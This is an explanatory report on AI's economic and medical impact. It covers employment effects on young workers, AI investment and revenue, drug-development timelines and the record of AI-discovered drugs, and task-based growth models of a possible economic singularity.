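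Organisations that are slow to change explain some of the gap between what employees report and what companies earn. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, describes a dinner at which one human resources executive said they had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had bought. Some banks are holding back AI agents because they fear liability if one buys something a customer did not want. Anthropic lists resistance to change within organisations as an obstacle to its growth in its filing for a public share offering.

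### Jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from Stanford, where Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study young workers as possible "canaries in the coal mine". In their August 2026 update, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A relative gap like this can exaggerate job losses. If the peers' employment had risen by 10%, for example, the exposed group's would have fallen by only 11%. The update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so the researchers are not claiming a general loss of work.

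The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official employment records. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reports that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average but had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects.

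The two results are compatible. Humlum and Vestergaard looked mainly at people who had jobs, but a firm that needs fewer workers can often stop hiring instead of laying people off. Small businesses in the PYMNTS survey were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. If larger firms do the same, people looking for a first job would suffer while the earnings of established workers barely changed. The Danish data also end in 2024, before AI agents were common, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

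The American gap may have other causes. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back, as The Decoder points out, which would have affected young programmers even without AI. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI has had some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. If the effect is real and lasts, Frey's argument suggests that firms that stop training junior lawyers and analysts will eventually have fewer experts able to check what AI produces.

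### Investment and revenue

AI companies are growing very quickly but still earn far less than others are spending on their behalf. The Indian Express puts Big Tech's planned spending on AI in 2026 at $650 billion. Tom's Hardware had earlier counted about $725 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone, after their first-quarter results, but that figure covers all their capital spending. Both figures are based on companies' plans rather than audited totals.

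The revenue figures are also unaudited. Most are annualised, meaning they are recent sales scaled up to a full year, and those sales may not last.

| Company | Reported annualised revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Near $70 billion, September 2026 | Axios, from unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | Above $65 billion, July 2026 | Reuters, from one unnamed source |

Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026) had put Anthropic's revenue at $47 billion slightly earlier, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025. Despite this extraordinary growth, its revenue was still only about 0.04% of the world economy.

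In late 2025, Mint cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that AI would need to bring in about $650 billion a year to justify the roughly $5 trillion that technology companies would spend by 2030. AI revenue was then about $50 billion. If the reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in about $135 billion a year, around a fifth of what JPMorgan thought necessary. At that rate of growth, AI companies could reach $650 billion well before 2030. But spending plans have grown too, so investors may now need more revenue than JPMorgan estimated.

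The research firm Gartner warns that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could lose value by 2030 if revenue falls short. Some companies building this infrastructure are also in debt, including CoreWeave, a cloud company that still loses money and owes about $50 billion.

Investors could lose a great deal of money on AI that people find useful. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion to build data centres with chips that last five years, and expects customers to pay $50 billion a year. Replacing the chips and paying lenders costs $30 billion a year, and electricity and staff cost another $10 billion, which leaves a yearly profit of $10 billion. If rivals then build data centres too and competition halves the price, the same usage brings in only $25 billion, and the company loses $15 billion a year.

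The company now takes in $25 billion a year and cannot repay its lenders. But its revenue still exceeds the cost of electricity and staff by $15 billion a year, so whoever takes over the data centres will keep them open. The investors have lost money because customers now get the same service for half the price.

Something similar could happen to the companies that develop the models. Slok thinks most established businesses will not pay for the latest model when a cheaper one can do the job. Those businesses would get most of the benefit, while developers would struggle to recover the cost of their newest models.

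A collapse in AI share prices would therefore be weak evidence against AI's usefulness, but it could slow AI's progress. Developers need huge sums to train each new generation of models, and Amodei's medical forecast depends on systems that nobody has built yet. If investors withdrew before those systems were built, people could still have cheap, useful AI without the cures he forecasts.

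## Medicine as a test of the promised benefits

Even if investors keep funding AI companies until powerful AI exists, the cures Amodei predicts would still have to go through testing and approval. Companies have taken thousands of drugs through this process, so there are good records of how long each stage takes and how many drugs fail at it. From these records, we can estimate how much sooner patients would get a new drug if AI sped up only part of the work.

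### Amodei's reasoning

Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for their field, because better analysis cannot make up for bad data. Amodei replies that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing the questions, running experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants, and inventing new ways of measuring things. It could therefore produce better data as well as analyse what exists.

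The discoveries he wants more of are mostly tools, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes and mRNA vaccines. Many began as small projects that few people thought promising, which is another reason he thinks talent matters more than money. Most also do not depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once.

Suppose a hundred discoveries each need three years of experiments. With enough laboratories, AI researchers could make all of them in three years. But if four of them each depend on the result of the one before, those four will take twelve years, however clever the researchers are. This is partly why Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year. Besides regulation, he acknowledges that biology is limited by noisy data, human experiments that can last decades, and a metabolism so interconnected that no one can predict the effects of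 changing one part.

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks these concessions don't go far enough. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he writes that human imperfections and legal constraints will slow progress more than Amodei expects. Readers of Amodei's essay on LessWrong objected that he was too cautious. One complained that he gives no reason for AI to stop near the level of the best humans, and another thought humanlike robots could make experiments at least ten times faster. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably keep getting smarter, but that extra intelligence will help less and less as other things become the limit.

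Some of his targets go beyond the trends he cites for them. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that rate they would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a century, but he suggests a reduction of 95% or more. He also calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century. Much of that gain came from preventing childhood deaths and can't be repeated. He acknowledges that another doubling would require slowing ageing.

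### From target to approved drug

A new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that researchers think they can act on to treat a disease. They design a compound that affects the target, test it in cells and animals, and then begin three phases of human trials. In the table, the discovery time comes from *AI in Drug Discovery*. The other times and the pass rates come from a 2021 report by BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, covering 2011 to 2020.

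| Stage | Purpose | Typical time | Share that pass | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Find a target and a compound | 3 to 6 years | No reliable figure | Most of the design work, less of the animal testing |
| Phase I | Check safety in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% | Little, but better compounds fail less often |
| Phase II | See whether the drug works in patients | 3.6 years | 29% | Recruitment and analysis, but not the wait for results |
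| Phase III | Confirm the effect in a large group | 3.3 years | 58% | The same as in Phase II |
| Regulatory review | Decide whether to approve | 1.3 years | 91% | Preparing and reading documents |

Multiplying the pass rates shows that about 8% of drugs entering Phase I reach the market. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives almost the same figure but a shorter median time for clinical development, 8.3 years. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of 10.8 years for the three phases and less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

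Even an impressive speedup on one task can do little to shorten a whole project. According to Anthropic, the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the preparation of clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*). Ten weeks is only a little over 1% of a fifteen-year project.

### If discovery took no time

If discovery takes four and a half years, the middle of the range, then trials and review bring the total to 15 years.

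| Change | Years from target to approval |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0 |
| Discovery takes no time | 10.5 |
| Trials take half as long | 10.4 |
| Both | 5.9 |
| Discovery takes no time, and trials and review take one year in all | 1.0 |

Making discovery instant would save 30% of the time needed to develop a drug, about as much as halving the length of trials. If powerful AI designed a drug on the first day the AI existed, patients would still wait ten and a half years for it, slightly longer than the period in which Amodei expects a century of progress. His forecast is therefore plausible only if trials become much faster or if drugs still in trials count as progress.

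Amodei does expect faster trials for drugs that work very well, with a delay of around a year. His reason is statistical. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each of two groups is:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the average benefit of the drug divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. A trial of a weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. Regulators also approve highly effective drugs more readily, and Amodei points out that COVID vaccines took only nine months. But some strong effects take a long time to appear. To learn whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers must wait until untreated people would have developed it. Amodei hopes reliable biological markers of ageing would shorten the similar wait in trials of drugs against ageing.

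Raising the success rate of clinical trials would give patients more drugs, but each one would take just as long to arrive. Of 100 drugs entering Phase I today, about 8 win approval. That number would be about 13 if the Phase I pass rate rose from 52% to 87.5%, or about 16 if the Phase II pass rate doubled instead.

A higher success rate saves time when researchers must learn from one failure before trying again. A drug that fails at the end of Phase II has taken 10.4 years, so if a second attempt starts then and succeeds, it arrives more than 25 years after the first began. If discovery took no time, the two attempts would take 16.4 years. Better predictions of which drugs will work in people could save more time than either change to discovery alone, but AI's record is weakest at making those predictions.

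### How AI-discovered drugs have done

The most widely cited count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who looked at 75 compounds that companies built around AI had taken into human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 compounds with Phase I results succeeded (about 87%), but only 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase II. Estimates of the industry's usual Phase II success rate range from BIO's 29% to about 40%, so AI-discovered drugs did no better than the upper estimate.

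*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase I mainly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and how the body absorbs it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase II tests the idea that acting on the drug's target helps people with the disease, and AI has not yet made such ideas more reliable.

The skin cream BEN-2293, from the British company BenevolentAI, fits this account. It met its safety goal in a trial of 91 adults with eczema but failed to relieve their itching or inflammation.

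Even the Phase I advantage may partly reflect a cautious choice of projects. Andreas Bender, a researcher in computational drug discovery, and his colleagues argue that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The Phase II sample is also too small to show whether AI is helping a great deal or doing harm, since four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

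There are more trials now but still few results. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that sells AI services to drug companies, cites a count of 117 drugs developed with AI that had entered human trials, of which only 8 had completed Phase II. As of July, industry trackers listed no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although the FDA does not record whether a company used AI.

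AI appears to have shortened discovery for some drugs. DSP-1181, which the British company Exscientia helped design, needed less than a year of exploratory research instead of the usual four and a half. In 2020 it became the first AI-designed drug to enter trials, but its developers dropped it after Phase I. Newer models can do more of this early work. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had designed small proteins that stuck to 14 of 15 chosen targets in laboratory tests, which is an early step towards a drug.

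Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, has had trouble reaching clinical trials. It builds on AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that won its creators a Nobel Prize. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first expected AI-designed drugs to be in trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not named a drug candidate by July.

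### Zasocitinib and rentosertib

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has come closest to approval. In September 2026 the FDA accepted an application from the Japanese company Takeda and granted it priority review. A decision is due in the first quarter of 2027.

Takeda tested a new psoriasis drug, zasocitinib, in two large Phase III trials. After 16 weeks, 61% and 52% of patients on the drug had improved by at least 90% on a standard psoriasis score, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). For apremilast, an older pill, the figures were 17% and 16%. Takeda (2026) reported that serious adverse events were more common with zasocitinib (3.0%) than with apremilast (1.5%) or the placebo (under 1%).

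These results are also a check on Amodei's point about strong drugs. With a gap that wide, about a dozen patients in each group would usually have been enough to show that zasocitinib beats a placebo. Takeda tested it in trials with nearly 3,000 people and followed some of them for more than a year. Large trials are needed to find rare harms. A company must treat about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one in 1,000. Strong benefits alone therefore do not make a trial small, though regulators may accept more uncertainty for a deadly cancer than for psoriasis.

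How much credit AI deserves is less clear. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes the drug, zasocitinib, as "designed with AI" without explaining how. Its original developer, Nimbus Therapeutics, worked with Schrödinger, a company whose software relies heavily on simulating the physics of molecules. Bristol Myers Squibb already sells a drug, Sotyktu, that acts on the same target. In the head-to-head trial, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. If regulators approve zasocitinib, AI will have helped make a better drug for a known target, which is valuable but a much smaller achievement than finding a new way to treat a disease.

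Rentosertib is a better test than zasocitinib of AI's understanding of disease. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says AI found both the target and the compound in under 18 months. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients at 21 Chinese hospitals and clinics, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, so chance could account for much of the difference. In July 2026, Insilico registered a Phase III trial with about 320 patients and a year of treatment.

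### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the kind of discovery Amodei's argument depends on. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for interesting forms of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for it and chose 20 to study further, work that would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a stretch of repeated DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. It was beside two genes, one for the enzyme and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic named it ART. Human scientists did the laboratory experiments.

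Nobody yet knows what ART does. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, one of CRISPR's pioneers, thought the finding deserved further study. No independent reviewers had checked the paper when Anthropic released it.

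Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same system for four years without publishing. The team had regularly used Claude for code and manuscripts and shared key findings with it, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on that work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

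NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It adds that Anthropic acknowledged the enzyme was already known and claimed only to have spotted the pattern around it. Mestre says his team had also found that pattern, more than a year earlier.

If Claude found the pattern independently, the fact that Mestre found it first does not count against Claude's ability. Agents would have needed less than a day of searching to reach something that specialists had also thought worth years of study. If Mestre's data reached the model, the achievement would be much smaller. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without seeing the training data and the exact prompts, which Anthropic had not published.

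Even a new gene editor would take years to help anyone. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023.

### Hinton and the radiologists

AI can also help patients without producing new drugs, by reading scans or advising doctors. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

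Ten years later, hospitals still cannot hire enough radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, according to the New York Times, and used AI widely to help them. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

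The forecast was wrong for several reasons. The FDA had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, but many detect only one condition, and Mousa notes that their accuracy often drops at hospitals whose scans differ from the training data. Radiologists also do much besides read images, which took up only 36% of their day when Dhanoa and colleagues timed them at three Vancouver hospitals in 2013. If AI did all the image reading, each radiologist could handle at most 56% more work. Demand for scans could grow by that much, particularly if faster reading made scans cheaper or easier to get.

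AI can help radiology patients even when a forecast about doctors' jobs is badly wrong. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support cut the number of scan readings by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29%. Radiologists still have full schedules, but other workers may not, because demand for translation or bookkeeping may not grow as demand for scans did.

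### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology failed more completely. After its Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM worked with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, on a system to recommend treatments. It sold the system to hospitals in several countries, including India and South Korea.

In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained internal documents that described the system's unsafe and incorrect recommendations. The New York doctors had trained it largely on a small number of invented patients, so it learned their preferences more than which treatments worked. Its advice matched that of local specialists in 93% of breast cancer cases at one Indian hospital, but in only 49% of colon cancer cases at a South Korean hospital, partly because doctors there prescribed different treatments for older patients and had to consider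 what national insurance covered.

Neither figure shows whether the system helped anyone. It could make a difference only when it disagreed with the doctors, and then someone had to work out who was right. In 2017, STAT found that IBM had published no research on how the system affected patients. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

Hospitals had good reason to want sound advice on cancer, so weak demand does not explain Watson's failure. Watson lacked the ability IBM had advertised, and the ability it did have was less useful in hospitals whose drugs and budgets differed from those in New York. A modern language model learns from far more medical text and could handle such differences better. But a hospital deciding whether to buy one would still need what IBM never supplied, a trial showing that patients do better with the system than without it.

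## What growth models say about an economic singularity

Making drug discovery instant would cut the time it takes to develop a new drug by only 30%, because trials would take as long as before. Economists have built models that apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They use them to estimate how much total output would rise if machines became very good at some kinds of work, and to identify the conditions under which growth would keep accelerating.

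Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. Growth at any steady rate is exponential and never reaches infinity. An economic singularity requires the rate to keep rising. If an economy doubled in 40 years, then in 20, then in 10, and the time kept halving, it would double infinitely many times within 80 years. A real economy would run into physical limits first, so the date at which a growth model reaches infinity is best read as a date by which the model has stopped applying. Explosive growth, often defined as 30% a year or more, is less extreme. At 30%, an economy doubles in under three years.

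### An economy made of tasks

Much of the economic work on AI and growth treats production as a set of tasks. Building a house takes a design, a permit, foundations and wiring, and either people or machines could in principle do each of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the most detailed recent version. The two Stanford economists describe output with a formula that, for a finite list of tasks, looks like this:

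Y = Z × (a₁Y₁^r + a₂Y₂^r + … + aₙYₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Y is total output, Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task that get done, and the a's are weights for how important each task is. Z covers other sources of productivity. A second formula gives the amount of each task:

Yᵢ = kᵢKᵢ + lᵢLᵢ

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the numbers of machines and workers assigned to the task, and kᵢ and lᵢ are how much of it one machine or one worker can do. Machines and workers are interchangeable within a task, so firms automate it when machines become cheaper than workers.

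The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Demirer and colleagues estimated at 0.25 for software, here measures how easily one task can replace another. When it is below one, a 10% fall in the price of one task leads firms to use less than 10% more of it relative to the others, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it. Every task is then also a weak link, just as a builder with unlimited free designs still cannot finish a house without wiring. With an elasticity of one or more, the formula would give infinite output as soon as a single task became unlimited.

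Computers are good evidence that the elasticity, σ, is below one. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, and firms use computers everywhere. Yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, because prices dropped faster than use grew. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Most estimates of how easily machines replace workers fall between 0.3 and 0.7. In this model, those estimates should be higher than σ because they also capture firms automating more tasks.

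### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If those tasks previously accounted for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the multiple is 1/(1−s). The table gives the result for that elasticity and two others.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
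|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by around 2% at most, unless the elasticity is well above 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that work done at a computer accounts for about a third of GDP. At their elasticity of 0.3, an AI that did all of this work perfectly and for free would raise output by just under a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar gain of 19% from replacing half of the economy's inputs, which is what the formula gives at an elasticity of 0.2. It was written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's latest essay.

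Most of the gain comes from making the last tasks free. At an elasticity of 0.5, making the first 90% of tasks free multiplies output by 10, and making the next 9% free multiplies it by 10 again. Once most tasks are free, almost all remaining costs come from the few still done the old way, so making one of those free raises output a lot.

The table leaves out workers who change jobs, so it may understate the gains. Suppose half of a firm's staff write reports and half check them, both tasks matter equally, and the elasticity is 0.5. If AI writes unlimited reports, output doubles. If the writers can then retrain as checkers, the firm has twice as many checkers and its output rises to four times the original level. The long-run simulations do let workers move this way, and they assume the moves happen smoothly.

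### One model, two futures

Jones and Tonetti first used the model to explain the past. A firm gains almost nothing at first when it replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machines keep improving and people improve only slowly. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated no tasks after 1950, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower.

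These figures depend on how many tasks firms had automated in each decade, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in different years. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation actually went half as fast as those answers imply, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

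They then added research to the model to simulate the future. Part of output pays for research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both ordinary production and research, which raises output and pays for more research.

The March 2026 version runs this loop at two speeds. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Amodei now says sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year might be possible, but even the fast simulation only approaches the bottom of that range by 2040.

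The fast simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the actual trend, and no productivity figure for 2025 comes close to that rate. If the whole economy instead began to behave like the computer industry in 2030, infinite income would come around 2070, roughly ten years later than in the simulation.

The estimates have changed with each draft. In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated that incomes in 2060 would be 19% above trend. *Past Automation and Future* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts infinite income about two centuries away even if machines eventually do everything. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides dated 1 May, shows a gain of about 15% by 2060 in the slow case and growth of 13% by 2040 in the fast one. The projected gains in the slow case have stayed modest throughout, and the largest change was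 adding the fast case in March.

### When growth explodes

The same equations can produce either outcome because everything depends on how strongly the research loop feeds itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number they call Φ. When the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, Φ is roughly:

Φ ≈ (p + x/(1−σ)) / g

Here p is how fast people improve at their tasks, set at 0.5% a year, and g is the economy's starting growth rate, set at 3%. The automation rate, x, is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Φ is about 1 in the slow case, where x is 1.7%, and about 2 in the fast case, where x is about 4%.

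Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1, but if Φ is above 1, it keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite at some date. That takes roughly 1/((Φ−1)g₀) years, where g₀ is the starting growth rate per person. The formula gives 23 years in the fast case, but the full simulation takes about 40 because weak links slow growth.

Even if a growth explosion is certain in a model, it may come too late to matter to anyone alive today, so the prediction alone says little about this century. With a more exact value of 0.95 for Φ, growth in the slow case never explodes. It eventually settles at 19% a year, but only after a very long time. If the elasticity were 0.35 instead of 0.3, the approximate Φ would be 1.04 and growth would explode in theory, but the rough formula would put the date many centuries away.

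It also makes little difference at first whether machines can eventually do everything. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions: that people always keep 3% of tasks, that their share shrinks towards zero, and that machines take over the last task at some date. In the slow case, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. In the fast case, they separate around the middle of this century.

### Why other economists get different numbers

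In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT used a task model to make a shorter-term forecast. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work, and that firms would find it profitable to automate about a quarter of that within ten years, or about 5% of all tasks. If costs on those tasks fall by about 14%, total factor productivity would rise by around 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

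Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of those choices in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). Using other values for the same quantities, they calculated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, which would leave productivity about 7% higher after ten years instead of 0.7%.

Acemoglu's estimate is low mainly because he expects AI to take over few tasks and save little on each. Weak links explain very little of it, because when AI lowers costs modestly on a small part of the economy, the gain is close to the share of work affected multiplied by the saving, whatever the elasticity. He took the savings from experiments with early chatbots, which probably understate what agents can save now. But managers in several surveys overestimate their own gains, so it would be rash to multiply his figure by ten based on what firms report.

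In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a much stronger assumption, that AI can replace human labour almost everywhere. A country that doubles its factories today cannot quickly double its workers, so each new factory adds less. If the workers are AI systems, a growing economy can buy more of them, and they produce more goods and ideas, which pay for still more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that growth about ten times faster than today's was plausible, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

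| Estimate | Assumption about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Takes over about 5% of tasks in ten years, with modest savings | 0.07 points more TFP growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Similar model, larger effects | About 0.7 points more TFP growth a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Continues the automation of the past 70 years | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Makes every industry improve like computers | Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
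| Erdil and Besiroglu | Replaces human labour almost everywhere | Growth around ten times today's is plausible |

The estimates differ mostly in their assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how soon firms will use it. Acemoglu could accept Erdil and Besiroglu's reasoning about an economy of AI workers and still think it is irrelevant to the next ten years.

### Looking for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in existing data. He argued that a singularity depends mainly on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If it can do so easily, productivity growth should speed up well before a singularity, and owners of capital should receive a rising share of national income. Information technology should also make up a growing share of total spending, even as its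 price falls. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

The figures in Jones and Tonetti allow a rough update of three of these tests. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as it would if a singularity were approaching, though the rise has other possible causes. The share paid for computers fell over much the same period, which is evidence against one. Growth has stayed near its old trend of 2% a year. Most of this evidence predates widespread business use of generative AI, so it cannot show whether that technology will change the pattern.

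Negative results also rule out less than they seem to. Nordhaus tested for a singularity in which computing easily replaces everything else, with an elasticity above one. In the fast case of Jones and Tonetti, growth explodes with an elasticity of only 0.3, because machines eventually take over the tasks that were holding output back. The share of income spent on computers could keep falling for years before that happened. The speed at which machines take over human tasks would be a better early sign, but economists can only estimate it. Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT for their estimates. In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024), Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu inferred the share of automated tasks from industry data by assuming that automation and better machines were the only sources of productivity growth.

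### Research aimed at the bottlenecks

The critics mostly accept the arithmetic of weak links but doubt that the links will stay weak. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to the January draft, points out that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, companies would aim their research at whatever was holding up production, and their incentive to do so would grow because the remaining human tasks would absorb more of the economy's spending.

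This objection has some force, but firms have always had an incentive to automate their most expensive tasks. The model's automation rate comes from decades when they were already trying, and already reflects any success they had. Coey's argument therefore depends on AI making such research more effective than it used to be. Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason for patience. Driverless vehicles finished a desert race run by DARPA, an American military research agency, in 2005. After more than twenty years of well-funded work since then, most cars still have human drivers.

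Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labour that grows as companies invest in it. AI could then directly relieve the shortage of slowly improving human labour. This seems right for tasks done at a computer, and it may already be starting in software. But if people must still do all the physical work, making every computer task free raises output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, or by half at 0.5. Digital workers could cause an explosion only if they also did physical work or designed machines that could do it.

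A related simplification may make the model too pessimistic. The model treats people and machines as alternatives within each task, so a machine never makes someone better at a task they still do. An electrician who uses AI to find a fault in half the time can get more of a bottleneck task done with the same labour. Coey thinks many people use AI this way, more as a partner than as a replacement. If that help kept improving, people's productivity at their tasks would grow faster than the 0.5% a year the model assumes.

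### Whether the past is a good guide

Many of the model's settings come from data about earlier technologies. Coey doubts that they will hold once AI does much of the research. One important setting is how much harder new ideas become to find. Jones and Tonetti assume that when the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research. AI could reduce the extra research needed by helping scientists find and combine old results.

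If it took only four times as much research, Φ in the slow case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Under the rough formula, the explosion would still be more than a century away if growth starts at 2%. So a large improvement in research would change the long-run outcome much more than the next few decades, unless machines also began taking over tasks faster.

The fast case added in March partly addresses Coey's criticism, since it assumes that AI breaks sharply with history. But it still has only one general stock of ideas, so it cannot distinguish AI that improves AI from progress in other fields. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

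The elasticity could also change. Many past estimates describe firms that kept roughly the same way of working, but a firm can sometimes redesign its work to avoid a bottleneck. A company short of contract reviewers might switch to standard contracts that need less checking. American factories gained most from electricity after this kind of redesign. Even a moderate change would matter, because at an elasticity of 0.75, automating a third of the economy would more than triple output. However, firms have had half a century to redesign their work around computers, and the share of income they spend on computers has still fallen.

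### Robots and the tasks that remain

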